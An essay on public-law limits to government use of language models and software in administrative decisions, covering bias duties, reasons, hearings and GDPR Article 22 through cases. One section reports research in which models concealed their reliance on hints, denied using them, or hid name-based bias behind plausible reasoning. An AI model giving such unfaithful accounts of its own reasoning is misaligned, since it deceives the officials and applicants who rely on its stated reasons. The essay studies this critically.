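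The legal scholar Paul Craig doubts that the ordinary rationality standard is strict enough for AI, and suggests closer scrutiny where AI threatens fundamental rights. Huq thinks the standard can stay as it is. He argues that if officials rely heavily on a system, information about its reliability may become so central that no reasonable authority would proceed without it. Huq's approach would be easier for a court to adopt because the test need not change, but a claimant would still have to meet a high threshold.

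Huq also cites *Balajigari*, a 2019 immigration case in which the Court of Appeal said that the wider an authority's discretion, the more it needs the relevant information. This principle helps people challenge decisions on many grants and licences but does little for asylum applicants, because anyone who meets the definition of a refugee is entitled to protection and the official has little discretion. An asylum applicant would do better to rely on what is at stake for her, which is why the barristers thought the Home Office was under a "heightened" duty. They thought it should measure both tools' errors, test for bias and for effects on the quality of decisions, consider alternatives and keep monitoring after the rollout.

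The Home Office has a reasonable defence of its use of interview summaries, because it ran a pilot, samples live summaries and tells caseworkers to read the transcript. The live results have weakened that defence. The department could rationally decide that its safeguards were enough when it knew only of a 9 per cent failure rate, but now that it knows of a 22 per cent rate, it has more reason to find out which facts are missing and whether caseworkers notice.

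The search tool may be the better target for a challenge. A caseworker can correct a bad summary by reading the transcript, because she knows which document to read. If the search tool misses a relevant country note, reading every note it did find will not reveal the gap. She therefore relies more heavily on the search tool, which is the one the department has stopped testing. The Home Office could answer that the notes are published and that experienced caseworkers know the main ones, but this is less convincing for new staff, who find searching especially time-consuming, according to the department's evaluation.

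A claimant could support her argument with the government's AI Playbook, which tells departments to test AI products fully before use and to check them regularly afterwards. Open Rights Group's *Digital Privacy* page reports that the Home Office has confirmed it did not follow the Playbook's principles. The barristers doubted that the whole Playbook binds the department as a policy, because much of it is too general, but they thought a court would probably consider it when deciding what was reasonable. It is probably now too late to challenge the rollout itself, so a claimant would have to challenge a refusal in which a caseworker had relied on one of the tools.

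### What bias means in law and in statistics

In public law, bias mainly concerns whether the decision-maker was impartial. Under *Porter v Magill* (2001), a court asks whether a fair-minded and informed observer would see a real possibility of bias, for example because an official has money at stake or has already made up her mind. In statistics, a system is biased if its errors tend in one direction, and people often call a system biased if it makes more errors about one group than another. If the summarising tool left out more of what women said than of what men said, it would be biased in the statistical sense, but the caseworker who relied on it could still be impartial. A woman refused asylum would then have to rely on equality law, or argue that the omitted material was relevant, rather than invoke the rule against biased decision-makers.

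That rule could still apply to some uses of a model. If a department's standing prompt asked only for reasons to refuse, an informed observer might well conclude that the department had decided in advance. An authority that used a company's model to assess a complaint against the same company might also breach the rule, even if the output was fair, because the test is how the arrangement would look to that observer.

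### *Bridges* and the duty to check for discrimination

The leading English case on statistical bias in software is *R (Bridges) v South Wales Police* (2020). The police had used cameras to scan faces in crowds and compare them with a list of people they were looking for. The claimant, Ed Bridges, argued among other things that they had breached the public sector equality duty. The Equality Act 2010 requires public bodies to have due regard to the need to eliminate discrimination and advance equality.

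The supplier would not reveal the details of its training data, which it considered commercially confidential. The Court of Appeal found no clear evidence that the software was biased by race or sex. Bridges still won on this point, because the police had never tried to satisfy themselves, directly or through independent verification, that the software was free of unacceptable bias. The judges understood why a company might keep its data secret, but held that the police still had to meet their own duty, which they could not delegate. They explained that the duty concerns process rather than outcome, partly because "good processes are more likely to lead to better informed, and therefore better, decisions".

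The police also pointed out that an officer checked every match before anyone acted on it. The court found this insufficient, because the duty concerns what the authority considers before and while it uses a system, and because people also make mistakes recognising faces. This part of the judgment could be a problem for the Home Office. If a caseworker reads the whole transcript, that may defeat a claim that she ignored something relevant, but it does not show that the department considered whether the tool works less well for some groups.

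The Home Office has done more than the police had. It completed equality assessments for both tools, and its pilot found no significant difference in outcomes for the applicants' most common nationality. But it acknowledged that the numbers were too small to test every characteristic. It had not published the assessments, so the barristers could not tell whether it had met the equality duty. Parliament has relaxed part of that duty for immigration decisions and allows ministers to authorise some distinctions based on nationality. Neither exception would excuse a department from considering whether its software discriminates by sex, for instance.

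### How to test a model without its training data

The Home Office told Open Rights Group that the training data belongs to the organisations that created it, and gave no details. *Bridges* does not require a public body to inspect the data if it can check the software in another way. Inspecting a general-purpose model's training data might not help much. An engineer can count the women's faces in a facial recognition system's training data, but nobody could read a language model's training text and predict which facts the model will omit when summarising an interview conducted through a Tigrinya interpreter. Open Rights Group has warned that models trained mostly on English-language, Western sources may misinterpret people whose first language is not English. The department can check for this directly by testing the summaries.

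The department could test the tool by changing a single detail in real transcripts, such as the applicant's sex. It would generate several summaries of each original and altered transcript, because outputs vary from run to run, and ask reviewers who do not know the purpose of the test to mark any missing key facts. This isolates the effect of the detail, but it does not suit every characteristic. For example, changing the religion of someone who fled religious persecution would alter the claim itself.

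The department would therefore also need to compare omission rates in real cases, grouped by sex, nationality, interpreter's language and type of claim. That requires a much larger sample than it has checked so far. To have an 80 per cent chance of detecting a difference between two groups, at the usual 5 per cent significance level, it would need roughly

7.84 × [*p*₁(1 − *p*₁) + *p*₂(1 − *p*₂)] ÷ (*p*₁ − *p*₂)²

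summaries from each group, where *p*₁ and *p*₂ are the two omission rates. If the tool left out an important fact in 10 per cent of men's cases and 15 per cent of women's, the department would need about 680 summaries from each. Splitting its 203 summaries into two equal groups would reliably reveal only a very large difference, such as 14 per cent against 30. Checking some 1,360 summaries would take a lot of staff time, but it would cover only about 2 per cent of the cases that Open Rights Group estimated for four months.

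An unequal omission rate in real cases would not prove that the model treated people differently because of their sex or nationality. One group's interviews might be longer, for example. The department would have to investigate the difference, and the equality duty would require it to consider what it found, though not necessarily to stop using the tool. If the difference put one group at a particular disadvantage, the department might separately have to justify it under the law on indirect discrimination.

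The results would apply only to the model version and prompt the department tested, so it would need to repeat the main tests after changing either. A department could reasonably use suppliers' published bias tests to choose between models. They would be a poor substitute for its own tests, because a supplier's general test is unlikely to measure what the model leaves out of an asylum interview.

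## Reasons for a decision and explanations written by a model

An applicant whose claim is refused rarely sees the summary the official worked from or the tests the department ran on its software. She sees the decision letter, and if it gives reasons, her lawyers will look there first for a missing fact or an ignored policy. A general-purpose model can write a good letter in seconds, so a good letter is weaker evidence than it used to be that anyone thought about the case.

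### When an official owes reasons

English law has no general duty to give reasons, but courts impose one where fairness demands it. In *Doody* (1993), the Home Secretary had set minimum terms for prisoners serving mandatory life sentences without telling them what the judges had recommended or why he had departed from it. The House of Lords held that he had to tell them, partly because a prisoner who does not know the reasons cannot tell whether they contain an error he could challenge. The minister had to show "how his mind is working", in a phrase that Sales quotes. Reasons can be short, but under *South Bucks v Porter* (2004) they must let the reader understand why the official decided as she did and what she concluded on the main disputed points.

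American agencies must state their grounds, at least briefly, when they deny a written application. A court then judges the decision on the grounds the agency gave, a rule that comes from *SEC v. Chenery* (1943). Managers of a utility company had bought its shares during a reorganisation, and the federal securities regulator refused to let them convert those shares on the same terms as other shareholders. The regulator relied on court decisions about managers' duties, but the Supreme Court thought those decisions did not support the refusal. The regulator's lawyers then offered a better argument, based on the regulator's own experience, but the Court would not uphold the order on grounds the regulator had not relied on. The regulator reconsidered, reached the same result for the better reason, and won when the case returned in 1947.

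In *State Farm* (1983), the Supreme Court added a standard for the content of the reasons, holding that an agency must examine the relevant data and show a rational connection between the facts it found and the choice it made. The agency in that case had repealed a rule requiring airbags or automatic seatbelts in new cars because it thought people would detach the belts, but it never explained why it did not require airbags instead.

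Canadian courts also start from the reasons. In *Vavilov*, the Supreme Court of Canada held that a decision must follow a coherent chain of reasoning and be justified by the facts and the law. A court may not uphold a badly reasoned decision by supplying better reasons of its own. Meurrens's *Judicial Review of Study Permit Refusals* summarises a 2023 ruling in which the Federal Court accepted that visa officers face a large volume of applications and can give brief reasons, provided that they explain the result and respond to what the applicant submitted.

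Continental systems mostly start from a general duty to give reasons. French authorities have had to state the legal and factual grounds for most unfavourable individual decisions since 1979. Section 39 of Germany's Administrative Procedure Act also requires an authority that exercises discretion to explain the considerations behind its choice. It exempts decisions issued with "automatic equipment" if the circumstances do not call for reasons. This exception suits printed notices that everyone understands. An authority that used a language model to refuse a licence would struggle to rely on it, because the model could easily have written reasons.

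Ferrari Zumbini's *Automated Administrative Decisions and Due Process* compares how European and other legal systems would treat a shop licence refused only because an AI program had given a "negative opinion". The refusal would be unlawful in nearly all of them.

### The Italian rulings on the teachers' algorithm

Italy's Council of State, the country's highest administrative court, adapted these duties to software in two rulings in 2019. After a reform in 2015, the education ministry had used an algorithm to assign thousands of teachers to posts. Some teachers had to move to distant provinces, while lower-ranked colleagues got the posts those teachers had wanted. In ruling 2270/2019, the court sided with a group of these teachers because nobody could establish how the algorithm had distributed the posts.

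The court thought automation well suited to simple decisions in large numbers. But it treated the algorithm as an administrative rule in technical form, so the algorithm had to be "knowable". The ministry had to be able to disclose who wrote it, how they developed it, how it reached its results, and which priorities and data it used. The ministry also had to explain the technical formula in terms that let citizens and judges understand the legal rule behind it.

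In December 2019, in another teachers' case (ruling 8472/2019), the court drew on EU data-protection law to set three requirements. The algorithm must be knowable, and a supplier cannot prevent this by claiming trade secrecy, because a company that sells such software to a public body accepts the consequences. The algorithm must not decide alone, so a person must be able to check its result and confirm or reject it. It must not discriminate, so the authority must use sound statistical methods and correct errors that could have discriminatory effects. The court also saw no reason to bar algorithms from discretionary decisions. Parliament has since passed similar rules in Law 132/2025, which, according to Ferrari Zumbini, requires public bodies to make the operation of AI understandable and its use traceable, and leaves a person solely responsible for each decision.

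A public body that uses a general-purpose model can meet the second and third requirements, at least in principle, by letting officials reject the model's drafts and by testing it for discrimination. Making the model knowable is much harder. In ruling 2270 the court described the algorithm's rule as one that people make and the machine only applies. This was true of the teachers' algorithm, which worked through rankings, preferences and vacancies in an order that an engineer could write down. Disclosing such a rule can immediately expose a mistake, even to people without technical training. The Regulatory Review's *AI as "Arbitrary" Intelligence* reports that a program used by the health department in Arkansas cut an amputee's home care because the patient had no "foot problems".

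Suppose an Italian town asks a language model to rank applicants for twenty market stalls. The town can disclose its prompt, the applications and the model's name and version. If developers have published the model, the town can also disclose the billions of numbers inside it. But none of this material contains a rule that, say, ten years of trading counts for more than a local address. The source code would not reveal such a rule either, because the code that runs a language model mainly describes how to do the arithmetic. Source code is useful when it contains a program's rules, as it did with Bosco, a program that determines who qualifies for a welfare subsidy in Spain. Spain's Supreme Court gave a non-profit organisation access to Bosco's source code in September 2025.

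The town could solve the problem by publishing its own points system, using the model only to find facts such as years of trading in each application, and having an official or an ordinary program add up the points. The rule would then be knowable, and applicants could check the facts. Alternatively, the town could let the model rank the applicants, test how changing one detail of an application affects the ranking, and publish the results. Ferrari Zumbini sees a general movement in this direction, from justifying the individual decision to justifying the automated process as a whole. But a stallholder would learn from such tests how the model usually treats local addresses, not why she came twenty-first. If the ranking alone decided the outcome, a court that applied the 2019 rulings strictly would probably find it not knowable.

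### Fluent reasons for either result

Judges have long treated good reasons as evidence that an official considered the case. This made sense while good reasons took thought to write. An official who had not read an applicant's study plan would have struggled to write two convincing paragraphs about its weaknesses, and trying to do so might have led her to read the plan and find that it had none.

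A model can write those paragraphs even if no one has considered the plan. It can also write two paragraphs in the plan's favour that are just as convincing, as the models in Blair-Stanek and Van Durme's experiment produced sound arguments for opposite winners. If letters granting and refusing the application would both be legally adequate, the adequacy of the letter the applicant received does not show why she received it.

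The one-line rationales ChatGPT wrote for cancelling humanities grants were easy to challenge because they were so poor, but a longer prompt could have produced a page of measured prose about each grant.

Model-written reasons can also help applicants, because a caseworker with forty files may otherwise choose a stock sentence that answers none of their points. An applicant who receives a longer letter can learn more about what to contest and has more statements to check against the file. The longer letter only helps if someone at the department has checked those statements first, or if the applicant has the time and money to sue.

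### Whether a model's stated reasons are the real ones

Researchers call an explanation faithful if it reflects what produced the answer. Many current models write out their reasoning before they answer, and this text can influence the answer because a model generates each word from all the words before it. An explanation written after the answer, like ChatGPT's rationales for the humanities grants, cannot have influenced that answer.

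In *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think*, Chen, Benton and colleagues (2025) at the AI company Anthropic tested the reasoning that models write before answering. They gave two models multiple-choice questions with and without a hint, such as a remark that a Stanford professor favoured answer A, or the answer itself in the question's metadata. When adding the hint changed a model's answer to the one it suggested, Claude 3.7 Sonnet's written reasoning mentioned using the hint in 25 per cent of cases and DeepSeek R1's in 39 per cent. Reasoning that left out the hint was longer on average than reasoning that mentioned it, so length does not indicate that an explanation is complete. *Reasoning Models Will Blatantly Lie About Their Reasoning* (2026) extended the experiment by asking models directly about unusual content in the prompt. The models still denied relying on the hints when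 the results showed that they had.

Government files contain many hints. A previous caseworker's note that an application "looks weak" could affect a model's recommendation as the professor's opinion did, while the draft reasons discussed only the applicant's evidence. The experiments used exam questions and models from early 2025, so the exact percentages are weak evidence of what would happen in a visa office today.

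In *Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability*, Karvonen and Marks (2025) studied a task closer to official work. They asked several models to decide whom to interview for a job, and changed the names on CVs to suggest a different race or sex. When they added realistic details, such as a description of the employer, interview rates differed by up to 12 per cent between groups, with the models favouring Black over white candidates and women over men. The models' written reasoning showed no sign that race or sex had played any part.

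A model's explanation may also describe how people usually do a task instead of what the model did. *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey et al., 2025) traced the internal calculations Claude 3.5 Haiku used to add 36 and 59. One set of calculations estimated the approximate sum while another worked out the last digit. When asked how it got 95, the model described carrying the one, the method taught in school. A model's explanation for recommending that a permit be refused could similarly describe how a careful official would have reasoned.

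Other results are more reassuring. Arcuschin and colleagues (2025), in *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning In The Wild Is Not Always Faithful*, asked models pairs of questions such as whether river A is longer than river B and whether B is longer than A. Some models systematically gave the same answer to both and wrote plausible arguments for each. GPT-4o-mini did this on 13 per cent of pairs, but Claude 3.7 Sonnet did so on 0.04 per cent when it reasoned at length. In 2025 METR, which evaluates AI systems, repeated the earlier experiments with hints so complicated that a model had to work through them in writing, and the reasoning nearly always revealed the hint.

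A model's written reasoning seems most reliable when the model needs it to reach the answer, such as when calculating an entitlement from many payslips. It is less reliable when the model can judge from a quick impression, for example whether someone seems credible or a business plan seems realistic, and many refusals depend on such judgements.

### Invented reasons with the right date

Courts distrust reasons that appear only after someone has sued. In *Ermakov* (1996), an English council refused to house a family who said they had left Greece because of harassment. The officer later told the court that he had refused for a different reason than the one in his letter. The Court of Appeal quashed the decision, holding that later evidence may clarify an official's reasons but generally may not replace them. Canadian judges take a similar view. Canadian Lawyer's *Federal Court remits case*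 describes a 2026 ruling, *Bista*, that government lawyers' reasons could not replace those of the visa officer who had refused a woman from Nepal a study permit.

Ferrari Zumbini reports that civil-law systems, including Italy's, are more suspicious of reasons given after a decision than English and American law, but some allow them in some cases. A German authority may supply missing reasons until the end of the court proceedings on the facts, and since 2004 France's Council of State has let authorities substitute a new legal ground under certain conditions.

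Sales thought courts should be as wary of late reasons for automated decisions as for human ones. But where an authority gave no reasons at the time, he thought there was an argument for being more willing to accept later ones, because a system may be unable to give reasons on the spot without losing its speed. That argument applies to a trained predictor, which produces only a score, but not to a language model, which can produce reasons immediately. He also warned that courts should be especially careful when the responsible official cannot explain the result herself, and this warning is more relevant to language models.

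These rules use timing to separate real reasons from invented ones, but timing is a poor guide when a model can write reasons within minutes. Suppose a caseworker decides on a hunch to refuse an application, asks a model to draft a refusal with reasons, and sends it, all within five minutes. The reasons are in the file with the same date as the decision, so the applicant has no objection under *Ermakov*, even though none of them is why the caseworker refused.

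American law responds more directly. In *Department of Commerce v. New York* (2019), the government said it wanted a citizenship question in the census to help enforce voting rights. The evidence showed that the commerce secretary had decided to add the question before looking for a reason. The Supreme Court sent the decision back because the stated reason was contrived. The Regulatory Review compares a model's unfaithful explanation to this kind of pretext, since in both cases the stated reason differs from the actual one.

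The comparison is limited because the plaintiffs in the census case had internal emails and testimony, and American courts seldom look behind an agency's stated reasons without strong evidence of that sort. The secretary also had a real reason of his own, whereas a caseworker who signs whatever the model drafts may have no reason beyond the drafted one for a court to find. An applicant challenging her decision would do better to argue that she never exercised her judgement.

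### Reasons that an official adopts and can defend

Public bodies can reply that courts have never had access to an official's mind. Ministers sign letters that civil servants wrote, and judges issue opinions that their clerks first drafted. People are also unreliable at reporting their own reasoning. In a Swedish experiment published in 2005, Johansson, Hall and colleagues asked people to choose the more attractive of two faces in photographs, then sometimes secretly handed them the other photograph. Most did not notice, and many gave reasons for choosing the face they had rejected. On this view, the law requires only reasons that an official adopts as her own and can defend against the evidence.

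In *Mehrara v. Canada (Citizenship and Immigration)* (2024), a case about a refused study permit, Justice Battista of Canada's Federal Court wrote that an officer's thoughts are "only marginally relevant, if relevant at all" to the assessment of the officer's reasons.

The Regulatory Review answers that courts accept being unable to see into human minds because they have no choice, while an agency can choose not to use AI. It adds that human officials swear an oath and work under transparency and whistleblower laws. This is a good argument against letting a model decide alone, but a weaker one against letting an official sign a draft the model wrote, because she has sworn the same oath and works under the same laws.

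A letter written by a model can give an official's reasons as long as she has really adopted them. If she reads the file, notes why she is refusing and asks a model to turn her notes into a letter, the reasons were hers from the start. If the model writes first, she can still adopt its reasons by comparing each one with the file, provided that she would change the result if the file did not support them. If she approves the draft because it reads well, she has not adopted its reasons and could defend the letter in court only by repeating it.

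Karvonen and Marks's experiment shows a kind of bias that even a conscientious official would miss. A model might score a candidate lower because of his name but write only about his lack of experience. The official could check every statement about his experience, find them all true and adopt them in good faith. Even a careful reading of the reasons would not reveal the influence of the name, so the authority also needs to test the model with altered files, such as copies with a different name.

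### Canadian visa refusals prepared with software

In a series of cases about a tool called Chinook, Canadian judges have tested reasons that software helped to produce. Immigration, Refugees and Citizenship Canada (IRCC) introduced Chinook in 2018 to cope with rising numbers of applications. Chinook runs in Excel and displays information from the department's main case system in a more convenient form. It also offers officers ready-made reasons for refusal, which they can adapt to the applicant. IRCC's briefing *Chinook Development and Implementation in Decision-Making* (2024) maintains that Chinook is not AI and makes no decisions or recommendations.

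The leading case is the Federal Court's *Haghshenas v. Canada (Citizenship and Immigration)* (2023). Majid Haghshenas, an Iranian who wanted to start a lift installation business in Canada, argued that AI had been used in refusing him a work permit. Justice Brown accepted that AI had assembled some of the material, but held that this was irrelevant because an officer had made the decision. He wrote that the court's task was to judge whether the decision was reasonable, and that to hold otherwise "would elevate process over substance".

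Prehar, in *Federal Court of Canada Jurisprudence on the use of assisted decision-making tools*, points out that nobody had explained to the judge how Chinook worked and that the government had not disputed the claim that it was AI. The best-known Canadian statement about AI in official decisions therefore concerns software that its owner says is not AI. Karas and Asadi (2026), in *Chinook and the limits of automation in Canadian immigration decision-making*, read the case as defeating general objections to the software but not a claim that it caused a particular error.

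Such claims are hard to prove. In *Raja* (2023), the applicant lost on this point because he had no evidence that Chinook had made the officer overlook anything. In another case, an applicant argued that his file notes showed that Chinook had made the decision before the officer opened the file. The Federal Court said the point "invites speculation" and then considered whether the decision was reasonable and fair. Karas (2026), in *AI and accountability*, observes that applicants must show how the technology affected their case but often cannot get the information they need.

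Applicants did better when they challenged the reasons themselves. In *Safarian* (2023), the officer's notes were mostly stock sentences. Justice Grammond said such language is not objectionable in itself, but the court must be satisfied that the officer considered the facts of the case. He found the reasons illogical and set the refusal aside. In *Khosravi*, decided the same week, an officer had not responded to a woman's detailed explanation of her study plan. The judge did not know whether Chinook had caused this, but warned that a refusal may well be unreasonable if a tool gives the officer a "truncated vision" of the application.

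*Mehrara* followed the same pattern. Fatemah Mehrara, who had a background in chemical engineering, wanted to study management in Canada so that she could run a production business, after the pandemic had halted her previous one. The officer could not see a "logical progression" in this plan. Justice Battista found that the officer had not explained why she rejected the applicant's detailed evidence, and sent the application to a different officer. But he rejected every argument about Chinook. He found the claim that it had fettered the officer's discretion speculative, and he kept the usual presumption that an officer has considered all the evidence. According to Administrative Law Matters, applicants are entitled to know "not much at all" about such tools, although the judge did criticise the department for deleting the software's output every day.

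This approach worked for Mehrara because the officer's reasons did not fit the evidence. A language model could have mentioned the chemical engineering, the earlier business and the courses Mehrara hoped to take, then found a plausible weakness in each. The reasons would not have contained the stock sentences that alerted judges in *Safarian* and *Khosravi*, and an officer who had read only the draft would appear to have engaged with the whole application. The presumption that the officer had considered everything would then be least reliable and hardest to rebut. A court might reasonably decline to apply the presumption where a model wrote the reasons and the officer cannot say what she read.

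No Canadian court appears to have ruled on this yet, and the nearest case ended without a judgment. In 2026 IRCC refused an application from a Dr Adé because of job duties she had never performed or claimed. The refusal carried a disclaimer about generative AI, which the Toronto Star believed was the department's first in a refusal. Slashdot's *Canada's Immigration Rejected Applicant Based On AI-Invented Job Duties* reports that, according to the disclaimer, an officer had verified all generated content and the department had not used generative AI to make or recommend a decision. The department reopened the file when her lawyer asked it to reconsider, according to the Jamaica Gleaner (2026).

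Dr Adé would probably have won in court without proving anything about the software, because the reasons contradicted her application. The disclaimer would not have helped the department much. Any officer who verified the text missed an invented job description. If the invented duties led to the refusal, the model influenced the decision even though nobody asked it for a recommendation. Departments have good reason to reopen such cases before a judge sees them. Prehar says many early Chinook challenges also settled, which delayed the first rulings.

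Applicants may at least spot these errors sooner, because IRCC now sends the officer's decision notes with refusal letters, according to its *Explaining application refusals* (2025).

Judges have been firm about invented legal authority, wherever it came from. *Horvath*, the November 2026 case, concerned the nonexistent citation in a decision to end a man's refugee status. Justice Grant sent the matter back to the tribunal. He said he would have overlooked a missing citation for a real case, but the tribunal had used an invented quotation to answer the central question, whether criminal harassment is a serious enough crime to exclude someone from protection. Mach reports that nobody argued AI was involved, that the man's own lawyer suspects carelessness, and that the tribunal's members have instructions not to use AI in their decisions.

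India's Gujarat High Court reached a similar result in a case where AI was known to be the source. LiveLaw's *AI-Generated Case Laws In Tax Order* (2026) reports that the court quashed the cancellation of a business's tax registration because the officer had relied exclusively on judgments generated by AI. An invented case does not always change the outcome. An English prosecutor cited one in her written decision to continue prosecuting a child, but the High Court found that the citation had made no difference, according to Bot Mutiny's *CPS Prosecutor Cited Nonexistent Case in Child Prosecution* (2026).

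## The right to be heard and statutory rights against automated decisions

The right to be heard should let an applicant learn what counts against her and answer it while the official can still be persuaded. Reasons usually reach her later, after a refusal. The right applies whatever tools the official uses. Newer statutes add rights against automated decisions, but most of these do not apply when a person plays a real part in the decision.

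### Knowing the case and answering it

English law usually requires an official to tell a person the gist of the case against her and let her respond. Lord Mustill explained in *Doody* that people can rarely say anything useful unless they know what may count against them. The Court of Appeal applied this rule in *Balajigari*, the 2019 immigration case. Several skilled workers had reported higher earnings to the Home Office than to the tax authority, and the Home Office refused to let them settle because it thought they had been dishonest. The court held that officials should first have told them of the suspicion and invited an explanation, since people also make innocent mistakes on tax returns.

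If a language model finds a discrepancy in an application, the official must still put it to the applicant before treating it as dishonesty, but need not say that software noticed it. This duty is strictest when an authority relies on material the person has not seen, accuses her of misconduct or takes away something she already has. An applicant who supplied all the evidence herself cannot expect the authority to point out every weakness in it before deciding.

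In the United States, the right comes from the Constitution, which forbids government to take a person's property without due process of law. Benefits that a person already receives under a statute count as property. In *Goldberg v. Kelly* (1970), the Supreme Court held that officials must give welfare recipients notice, with reasons, and a hearing before stopping their payments. Courts now decide how much process is due under *Mathews v. Eldridge* (1976), weighing the importance of the benefit to the person, the risk of a mistake and how far another safeguard would reduce it, and the burden on the government. Evidence that a model often makes mistakes would bear directly on the second factor. First-time applicants have a weaker claim because they may not yet have a property interest in the benefit.

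Section 28 of Germany's Administrative Procedure Act requires a hearing before an authority interferes with someone's rights, but lets the authority skip it when issuing decisions with "automatic equipment". Like the similar exception to the duty to give reasons, this would rarely excuse an authority that used a language model. Article 41 of the EU Charter guarantees the right to be heard by the EU's own administration. In *Case 1*, Parona (2026) discusses the restaurant owner whose aid application was blocked by a website, and concludes that an EU body would have violated this right if it had treated her the same way.

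### Whether she must learn about the model

English courts have reached different answers on whether public bodies must disclose the method behind a decision. In *Bushell* (1980), people objecting to a motorway wanted to question officials about how the department forecast traffic. The House of Lords held that the inspector could refuse, and that the minister did not have to reopen the inquiry when the department later revised its method. In *Eisai* (2008), the body that assesses medicines for the health service had relied on an economic model in a spreadsheet to restrict an Alzheimer's drug. It gave the manufacturer a copy that could not be run. The Court of Appeal held that fairness required a working copy, because the company could not otherwise test the calculations.

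Neither case supports a general duty to disclose that an official used a language model. An applicant loses nothing by not knowing that a model tidied the grammar of her refusal letter. The argument for disclosure is stronger if knowing would change what she tells the decision-maker. With the Home Office's asylum tools, for example, a caseworker might rely on a two-page summary of a long interview. An applicant who knew this could put her most important evidence in a short letter and ask the caseworker to read it.

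Whether an applicant should see an AI summary of her statement depends on what is in it. A faithful summary adds nothing to the case against her. But if the summary adds that her dates are inconsistent, it contains a new accusation, and an official who relies on it should let her answer, just as if a colleague had made the point. The official can't tell whether the summary is faithful without comparing it with the file. Sending it to the applicant before deciding would take some time, but she knows the facts and has every reason to look for mistakes.

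*Lumba* may already entitle a claimant to the substance of any test in the prompt. *Eisai* might support a request for the prompt itself where the model's output was central to the decision. With the prompt, the documents and the name of the model, the claimant's lawyer could correct an error in the file and run the prompt again, but would have to run it many times because the model's answers vary.

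The right to be heard also requires the decision-maker to consider the person's answer. If a department feeds that answer into the model and the official reads only the revised draft, nobody with the power to decide has heard the person.

French statute requires an authority to state in a decision that it used an algorithm, and to explain the algorithm on request. Lanna (2026), in the French part of *Case 1*, lists what the explanation must cover: how far the algorithm contributed to the decision, what data it used and where they came from, the parameters and their weighting in the person's case, and the operations it performed. Since July 2020, a person has been able to have a decision annulled if it omits the statement, at least where the decision was fully automated. An authority using a language model can easily include the statement, but it cannot explain how the parameters were weighted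 in the person's case.

### Arkansas and the notice that explained too little

Arkansas pays carers to help disabled people at home. Nurses used to decide how many hours each person received, but in 2016 the state's Department of Human Services replaced their judgement with an algorithm. It cut one amputee's care because the patient had no "foot problems". According to midpage (2017), a legal research service, the algorithm put each person in a tier with a fixed number of hours, which nurses could not adjust. The Associated Press (2018) reported that about 8,000 people received care under the formula.

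Bradley Ledgerwood, who has cerebral palsy, and Ethel Jacobs, who had Alzheimer's disease, sued the Arkansas Department of Human Services in federal court, before Judge Marshall, after it reduced their hours of care. In January 2017 seven people, including Ledgerwood, also sued in state court. They alleged that the department's algorithm had cut their hours by an average of 43 per cent, according to *Arkansas Department of Human Services v. Ledgerwood* (2017), in which the Arkansas Supreme Court upheld a temporary order protecting them.

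The plaintiffs won the main case in May 2018. The Arkansas Department of Human Services' *Court Ordered Information* records the judge's finding that the department had not properly notified the public when it adopted the algorithm, because the notice did not specify the nature and significance of the new method. Someone reading the notice would not have learned that a formula was about to replace her nurse's judgement, so she would have had no reason to object.

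That ruling concerned notice to the public about a rule, so it did not settle whether the department could explain each person's cut. In *K.W. v. Armstrong* (2015), a federal appeals court considered letters to disabled adults in Idaho whose care budgets the state had reduced using a formula. The court upheld an order protecting them because the letters had not adequately explained why their budgets fell. In 2017 a federal judge in Houston let teachers pursue a due process claim over performance scores from a company's secret formula, because they could lose their jobs over scores they had no way to check.

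After the challengers won, federal officials, whose approval the programme needed, told Arkansas that it "may not use nurse discretion" to set hours, as it had before the algorithm, according to the Arkansas Democrat-Gazette's *DHS told to apply disabled care tool*. The department then adopted an emergency rule that kept the algorithm in use. The trial judge held the department in contempt, but the state's Supreme Court overturned his finding by five votes to two, the newspaper reported. A public body can often fix defective notice by giving better notice of the same rule.

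Delay can also make a later victory worth much less. *Elder v. Putnam* (2021), in the U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of Arkansas, concerned a woman in the same programme whose benefits the department had ended. The department issued its notice in March 2019 and did not withdraw it until June 2020. The plaintiffs argued that restoring her benefits did not make up for the care she had gone without.

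If a language model had set the hours instead, nobody could have traced a cut to a rule, but the model could have written each person a letter explaining hers. A letter saying that she can now dress herself appears to give good notice, because she can reply with a doctor's report that she cannot. But her reply is useful only if the official will restore the hours once she disproves the reason. If the department runs the file again and sends her a different reason for the same cut, she never had a real opportunity to contest the decision.

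### Article 22 of the GDPR

Article 22 of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) gives a person the right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if it has legal effects for her or affects her in a similarly significant way. Refusing her a permit or a benefit would qualify. The prohibition does not apply if the decision is necessary for a contract, if she has explicitly consented, or if EU or national law authorises it and provides suitable safeguards. Public authorities mostly rely on the last exception, and the German and French laws on full automation provide the authorisation it requires.

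If the exception for contracts or consent applies, the person affected can insist that a human intervene, give her point of view and contest the decision. If legislation authorises the decision, that legislation must protect her. The GDPR also entitles her to "meaningful information about the logic involved". It protects only individuals, so a company refused a licence cannot use Article 22. A separate directive covers police work. Article 22 also excludes people whose decisions were really made by a human, and they are the largest group it leaves out.

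The EU's Court of Justice (CJEU) narrowed that gap in *OQ v Land Hessen* (2023), a case about SCHUFA, a German credit agency. A bank refused a woman a loan after SCHUFA gave it a low score for her. She asked how SCHUFA had calculated the score, but it refused to reveal the weightings and said the bank had made the decision. The bank could not have explained the score either. The court held that producing the score was itself an automated decision if the bank "draws strongly" on it.

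*CJEU’s first ruling on Article 22 GDPR*, an article from the barristers' chambers Cloisters, highlights the finding that a low score led to refusal "in almost all cases". The CJEU also feared that companies could get around Article 22 if the law treated the score as mere preparation (quoted in Law360's *Major EU AI Banking Ruling Will Reverberate Across Sectors*). But it did not investigate how heavily the bank relied on the score, and took that from the German court's description (Verfassungsblog, 2023). The ruling therefore gives little guidance on how strong the reliance must be.

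### When a model's recommendation is itself a decision

Suppose a central agency runs a language model and sends its recommendations to local licensing offices. The agency's position closely resembles SCHUFA's, since a local official may be unable to explain a recommendation that another body produced. If one authority both runs the model and makes the decision, the ruling is less clearly applicable, because the applicant can ask that authority to explain the whole process. The concern about circumvention still applies, however, and the authority should not avoid Article 22 just by calling the model's output a draft.

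It is harder to show that officials draw strongly on the recommendations. If the model recommends refusing 1,000 applications and officials refuse 980 of them, that is "almost all cases", but an accurate model and careful officials would also agree most of the time. A better test would be to give the same files to officials who have not seen the recommendations. If they refuse about 980, the model probably made little difference. If they refuse only 800, the recommendations seem to account for about 180 refusals.

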